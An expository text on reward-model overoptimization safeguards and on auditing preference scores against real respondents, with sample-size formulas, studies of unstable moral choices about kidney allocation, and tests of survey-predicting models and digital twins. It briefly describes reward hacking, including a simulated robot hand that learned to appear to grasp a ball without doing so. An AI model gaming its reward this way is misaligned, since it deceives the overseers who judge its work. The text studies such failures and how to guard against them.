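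The example is deliberately extreme because training changes only h. In the earlier case of one-word answers, it changed only the output weights. Real training changes both, and a model with more features could learn to avoid "Never" without moving towards "Yes". The risk is greatest when the chosen and rejected answers are similar, because the small difference between them may point towards something quite different from both. An easy check is to track the probability of the chosen answers during training. If that probability falls, the developer should sample from the model to see which answers have replaced them.

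### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence penalty or early stopping | Very little computation | Somebody has to find the right strength |
| Pessimistic scores | An estimate of uncertainty | Misses mistakes the model is confident about |
| Ensemble of reward models | Training and running every member | Members often share mistakes |
| Fresh comparisons | New human judgments in every round | Gains shrink from round to round |

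The penalty is already part of the standard objective, but the evidence for it is modest. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. To choose β, a developer needs trustworthy judgments of the policy's answers at several values of β. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure automates the choice but also needs examples with both proxy and gold scores.

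Careful tuning may be enough for best-of-n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that if the reward model ranks most pairs of typical answers correctly, best-of-n with the right n achieves the best possible win rate, the share of comparisons that its answers win against the starting model's. However, a win rate counts all losing answers equally, even if some are dangerous and others are only dull.

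Pessimistic methods lower the scores of options that the data say little about. For a weighted sum of features, a common version is

r(x) − c · √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

where x is the difference between the option's features and those of a reference option, V is the sum of the tables ddᵀ over all compared differences d, and c sets the degree of caution. The deduction is large in directions that the comparisons neglect. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear scores, a policy trained on pessimistic scores can succeed where one trained on the ordinary fit fails, if the data cover the relevant options well enough. But pessimism cannot correct an error in the formula itself. In the earlier example of a chatbot that praises its users and takes their side, more data would have shrunk the deduction without testing whether the two effects add up.

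Another form of pessimism penalizes answers that were rare in the starting model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) introduced such a method for best-of-n. According to Sriraman and Block, it prevents the decline at large n in theory, but in practice well-tuned ordinary best-of-n mostly did better or needed fewer samples. Their own variant penalizes a policy for making answers more than M times as likely as they were in the starting model. In the strictest version, no answer may exceed that limit. With M = 2 in the three-answer example, the overrated answer can rise only from 2% to 4%, the best answer gets the other 96%, and average quality is 0.88, higher than with any β or n. With M = 50, the overrated answer could rise to 100%, so this method needs tuning too.

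An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models or takes the lowest. Oprea and Bâra conclude from earlier studies that ensembles make scores more robust but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit. As with the voter models, averaging cannot remove shared errors. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging five of them reduces the total variance by 40%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than 50%. Models trained on the same comparisons will share many errors, such as a bias toward length.

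New comparisons drawn from the current policy are more likely to include the answers that the search wrongly favors. In the three-answer example, only 2% of random pairs from the starting model compare the best answer with the overrated one. At β = 20, 34% of pairs from the policy do, so even a small new sample would reveal the error. Brodkey and colleagues prove a related advantage for choosing among m fixed options. Their guarantee requires a number of comparisons proportional to m − 1 if one option in each pair comes from the current policy, and to m(m−1)/2 if the pairs are random. For 100 options, these factors are 99 and 4,950.

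Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by b·d·ln k. They assume that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up to d. Under these assumptions, going from one round to two raises the score as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites an analysis of repeated training that also found slower overoptimization and diminishing gains.

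New comparisons correct only the mistakes that respondents can see. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it. More comparisons from people watching from the same angle would have rewarded the same behavior.

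## Checking predictions with the people they stand for

When respondents can see what matters about an option, asking them is the most direct test of an extended score. A developer can ask people to rank some options that the score has already ranked and compare the two rankings, much as passenger counts eventually tested the BART forecast. The Habermas Machine includes such a check, because group members vote on the winning statements. The Moral Machine system could have included one by asking a sample of its voters to judge some new dilemmas.

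### Running an audit

1. Fix the score and the aggregation rule it should follow. A Borda rule also needs a fixed set of opponents.
2. Sample pairs of unseen options. Take some from ordinary use and some from the policy trained on the score, because optimization makes overrated answers more common.
3. Record the predicted winner and the predicted share for every pair before anyone votes. Otherwise it is tempting to drop awkward pairs later.
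4. Put the pairs to some of the original respondents and to a fresh sample of the population, and mix in a few old pairs.
5. Ask some people the same questions again after a week or more.
6. Compare predictions with answers, overall and by group. Count inversions separately from errors that only change the size of a majority.

The fourth step makes it possible to tell several failures apart:

| | Old pairs | Unseen pairs |
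|---|---|---|
| Original respondents | Have their views changed? | Does the score extend to new options? |
| Fresh respondents | Does it extend to new people? | Does it extend to both at once? |

An audit needs to report results for each group separately because an overall majority can hide a smaller group's disagreement. Suppose 80% of the population belongs to one group, in which 70% prefer option a, and the other 20% belongs to a second group, in which only 10% prefer it. Overall support for a is 58%, so a score that ranks a first passes the audit even though it contradicts the preference of 90% of the smaller group.

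### How many people to ask

Suppose the score ranks a above b, but a share p of the population, more than half, prefers b. By the usual normal approximation, the number of people needed to show that majority is

n = (1.645 · √0.25 + 0.842 · √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.645 comes from a one-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a majority for b when people are evenly split. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true majority. For p = 0.6 the formula gives (0.822 + 0.412)² / 0.01, or about 153 people, at least 87 of whom must choose b to conclude that a majority prefers it.

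| True share preferring b | People needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 617 |
| 60% | 153 |
| 70% | 37 |

These numbers are for one pair and one group. Getting a separate result for each of five groups would take 765 people at p = 0.6. Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Among 100 evenly split pairs, about five would look like inversions, so it makes sense to test suspicious pairs again with a second sample. If only 80 of 153 people choose b, the result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the score ranks the pair correctly.

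A developer who wants to know how often the score is badly wrong should spend the budget on many pairs with fewer people each, since a small sample is enough to detect a lopsided majority. If 300 randomly chosen pairs contain no inversion, the true inversion rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

### Model error and unstable answers

A prediction about one person can fail because the model is wrong or because the person would have answered differently on another day. Repeat questions separate the two. Suppose a model predicts 75% of individual answers correctly, and people who get the same question twice give the same answer 82% of the time. If everyone gives their usual answer with probability m, two answers match with probability

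m² + (1 − m)²

which is 82% for m = 90%. Even a perfect model, which always predicts the usual answer, would then be right only 90% of the time. Of the 25 points of error, 10 come from unstable answers and 15 from the model.

That is the most favourable reading of the 82%. The figure would also be 82% if 64% of people always gave the same answer and 36% answered at random, and a perfect model would then be right 82% of the time. The ceiling therefore lies between 82% and 90%, and at least 7 points of the error come from the model. Asking people more than twice narrows the range.

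### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order to make the repeats harder to recognize. The results cover the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

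On three of the repeated pairs, over 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the other three, where the majority was between 53% and 72%, individuals gave their usual answer 86–88% of the time. That is less stable than it sounds, because someone who chose by coin toss 20 times would score about 59%. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on each of the six pairs.

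Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the divided pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, on one pair 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. Answers were also less stable when a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the person's choices gave the two patients similar scores. These close calls are also the cases that reveal most about how people weigh the features.

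An audit needs more people if their answers waver. Suppose 60% of people lean towards b and everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time. The expected vote for b is then 0.6 × 86% + 0.4 × 14%, or about 57%, and showing a majority takes about 300 people instead of 153. Like the prediction errors in virtual democracy, wavering can even reverse a majority if the majority wavers more than the minority. If 55% lean towards b but give that answer only 75% of the time, while the other 45% give their usual answer 95% of the time, b's expected vote in a single round is 43.5%. A score that predicted a win for b would then seem to have the order backwards, even though it matched what most people usually choose.

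Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared its predictions with those from other sessions on all 5.76 million possible pairs. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people did so for about 73%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used all their sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so had more fitting error. When the researchers simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions still made the same prediction for only 89% of pairs, so about half of the disagreement within a person may come from fitting a model to 60 answers.

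### What the fitted weights leave out

A multiple-choice audit can show that a model is wrong without showing why. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about the same kind of decision and asked for their reasons. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear versions of a feature. For instance, someone might ignore a patient's drinking below a certain level. A weighted sum counts every drink equally, so it would score two light drinkers differently even if both were below that level.

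Some participants dropped features to simplify the choice, and others gave each patient points. Four changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some noted that more information about the patients might change their decision. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is, but they suggest asking a few people in every audit to explain their choices, since people can easily describe a threshold that would be hard to infer from a handful of votes.

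Trade-offs between features were also the weak point in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025 on kidney allocation decisions without first fitting them to anyone's answers. When patients differed only in age or only in drinking, most models chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as people did. When the younger patient drank more, people tended to choose the younger patient, while many models chose the lighter drinker. On pairs of patients from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, the models matched people's choices where nearly everyone agreed, but on several pairs that divided people, most models chose the patient the majority had rejected.

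The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2–6.2% of each model's answers. When Dickerson and colleagues added a coin toss as an option, people chose it regularly and the models hardly ever did.

The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller language models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other ten. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58.0% to 76.7%, about the same as a simple decision tree's (77.6%). These models had no information about whose answer they were predicting, so they could do no better than predict the more popular choice every time. On the 14 pairs above, that strategy would have been right 82.7% of the time, so 77% may be closer to the highest accuracy possible than it looks.

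The models' coin tosses were much less accurate. Over 60% of them were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted a coin toss. A model can therefore learn roughly how often people hesitate without learning which cases make them hesitate.

### Score gaps and divided raters

Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to two answers when people disagree about which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two collections of chatbot comparisons in which several people had judged each pair. Leaving aside ties and slight preferences, the judges disagreed about the better answer in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a hand-checked sample of these pairs, length was the most common source of disagreement. Mistakes in the answers played a part in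 only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively, so most of the disagreement came from differences in taste or in how people read the prompt.

For one model trained on the combined ratings from HelpSteer2, the gap between the two answers' scores was on average

- 1.57 points when the judges agreed on a winner
- 1.34 points when some judges strongly preferred one answer and some the other
- 0.86 points when most judges called it a tie.

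The two answers in a pair thus scored nearly as far apart when people were sharply divided over them as when people agreed. A small gap between scores was useless as a sign of disagreement. For every ordinary reward model tested, it scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One likely reason is that two answers also get similar scores when everyone considers them equally good.

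Zhang and colleagues did better by predicting how ratings would spread. One of their models estimates the average and variance of each answer's ratings. Another estimates the probability of every rating from 1 to 5 and flags answers that are likely to get both 1s and 5s. These models scored 0.58–0.65 at detecting pairs of answers that divide people, and they predicted people's choices about as well as ordinary models. A score of 0.65 means that a pair that divides people is ranked as more divisive than a pair that doesn't 65% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which pairs to show to people first, but far too inaccurate to replace asking them.

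An inversion also matters less if people are happy with both options. In Chua, Lee and colleagues' *Hidden Consensus* (2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged AI-written answers to 107 prompts about local life. Each prompt had three answers, three people judged each answer, and they could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three judges. A procedure that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the rest.

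Chua and colleagues interpret the discarded answers as views that make sense within different cultural or historical frames. Their written examples support this interpretation, but the 79% figure doesn't. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if each judgment were an independent draw with that probability, 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-approved answers. The figure is better evidence that people often find several answers good enough. An audit should therefore have people judge whether each answer is acceptable as well as which is better. The developer can then distinguish a reversal between two acceptable answers from one that puts an unacceptable answer first.

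### Answers to questions nobody asked

Opinion surveys make large audits easy, because researchers can hide the answers to a question, predict them and compare the predictions with the actual answers. Several recent tests did this or asked new questions afterwards.

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used 3,699 questions from the US General Social Survey, which 68,846 people answered between 1972 and 2021. Their model combines a language model's embedding of the question with features it learns for each respondent from that person's other answers. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) predicted the distribution of answers within groups, such as people living in the southern United States. They trained language models on 3,229 questions from one polling organization and tested them on other topics and on another organization's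 survey.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins, which are language models given detailed information about one person so they can answer in that person's place. Each twin had its person's answers to over 500 questions. The researchers ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared their responses with the twins' on 164 outcomes. The most recent test, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), compared how well a small specialized model and two general ones, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, predicted survey answers in Europe.

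| Test | Individuals | Averages or distributions | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee | A "yes" ranked above a "no" 70% of the time | Within 5 points in 17.5% of cases | Less accurate for racial minorities, people on low incomes and political independents |
| Suh and colleagues | Not predicted | Error about three times that of a human sample | Training removed 38–54% of the avoidable error in each of 22 groups |
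| Peng and colleagues | Correlation of 0.20 | Off by 0.35 standard deviations | Less accurate for people with less education or income |
| *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* | Not predicted | 3.3–4.7% of answers in the wrong category | Direction of group differences right in 81–84% of cases |

The result in the first row is very different when the survey has asked the same question in other years. Kim and Lee's estimates for a missing year were then within 5 points of the true figure in 73.6% of cases. Filling a gap in a known series is therefore little evidence that a model can handle a new question. Five points is a demanding standard, though, because the General Social Survey and another national poll differed by 11 points on average when they asked closely matching questions in the same year.

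High accuracy for individuals can also mean very little. Peng and colleagues measured how close a twin's answer was to the person's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629, and twins that knew only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. The 500 answers did help tell people apart, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.20. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins predicted a population average about as well as a sample of ten people would. The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Newer base models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not change these results much.

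*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) had more encouraging results with twins of over 1,000 people, built from two-hour interviews. The twins matched people's survey answers 85% as often as the people matched their own answers when asked again. But a high score like this can hide how poorly the twins predict differences between people. On public spending on health, the twins reached 91% of people's own consistency, yet the correlation with individual answers was only 0.36. If most people want more health spending, the twins can match most answers without predicting who disagrees. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which used personality questionnaires, also concluded that a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual.

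Accuracy also depends on how much information the model has about the person's views on the topic. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) gave three recent language models 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers to a survey and had them predict the rest. They compared the models with a simple method that copied the person's answer to the most similarly worded question. The models always did better than copying on a public survey about self-driving cars. On an unpublished survey about light electric vehicles, they did no better than copying when given only 20% of the answers (about four). The public survey, or others like it, may have been in the models' training data.

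The model that best predicts answers is not always the best at predicting how groups differ. In the European test, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate on new questions, with 3.3% of answers in the wrong category, but it got the direction of group differences right less often (80.9%) than the specialized model (84.3%). A statistical model based on demographics was right 76.8% of the time. Even the specialized model reversed or missed about one difference in six, and each of these errors could lead a planner to favour the wrong group's option.

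### When to use the score, abstain or ask again

Predictions tend to agree with people when nearly everyone prefers the same option, when the options differ in one familiar feature, or when people have already answered the same question at another time. Inversions are more likely when features conflict and people divide over the trade-off, when the topic is new and the model has few related answers, and among options that a policy selected for their scores. Groups that the model predicts poorly need their own check. A developer can sort options along these lines, audit each kind separately, and act on the result:

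| Audit result for this kind of option | Action |
|---|---|
| People agree with the score in every group tested | Use the score, and audit again whenever the policy changes |
| A stable majority disagrees with the score | Stop using the score here and collect new comparisons |
| People are divided, but each gives the same answer again | Abstain, because the dispute is about values and not about predictions |
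| The same people change their answers | Ask again later, with more information; if they still waver, treat the pair as a tie |
| Most people accept both options | Either will do, so the score may break the tie |
| Nobody has checked | Ask before relying on the score |

Abstaining means different things in different systems. A chatbot can ask what the user wants or offer both answers. In training, developers can leave out the divided pair so that the language model doesn't learn one side's taste as if everyone shared it. In kidney allocation, somebody still has to decide, so abstaining means passing the case to people who are accountable for the decision.

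Asking costs money, so it helps to have a threshold. Let q be the share of audited pairs of this kind on which the score matched the majority, L the harm of a wrong verdict and c the cost of asking enough people to settle the pair. Asking is worthwhile if

(1 − q) · L > c

With L = 100 and c = 10, a developer should use the score if q is 95% and ask if q is 80%. The developer has to get q from the audit, not from the size of the score gap.

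Asking the same people a question again is worthwhile mainly where individual answers matter. Boerstler and colleagues advise doing this, at different times, when a question is difficult and 80–90% stability isn't good enough, as with decisions about who gets a scarce organ. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers matches it about 95% of the time. One session is enough for choices that are clear to nearly everyone.

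Predictions can also make a human check slightly cheaper. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, combine a model's predictions for a large population with a smaller sample of real answers:

estimate = average prediction for the population + average of (answer − prediction) in the sample

Suppose a model predicts that 62% of a large population will support an option. Among 153 people drawn from that population, it predicts 61% support, but only 52% actually support the option. The model overestimated support in the sample by 9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the population is 62% − 9%, or 53%. This estimate is right on average even if the model is biased, because the sample measures the bias.

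The gain in precision depends on R², the share of the variation in answers that the model explains. With n answers, the corrected estimate is about as precise as a survey of n/(1 − R²) people, so if R² is 10%, 153 answers give about the same precision as 170 would without the correction. Across 83 questions from two large US surveys, Wei and Zhu found gains of about 7–12% with models trained on survey data, and smaller gains with language models. The correction applies only to the question that the sample answered. An option nobody in the sample judged needs its own answers, because the model's bias may differ there.
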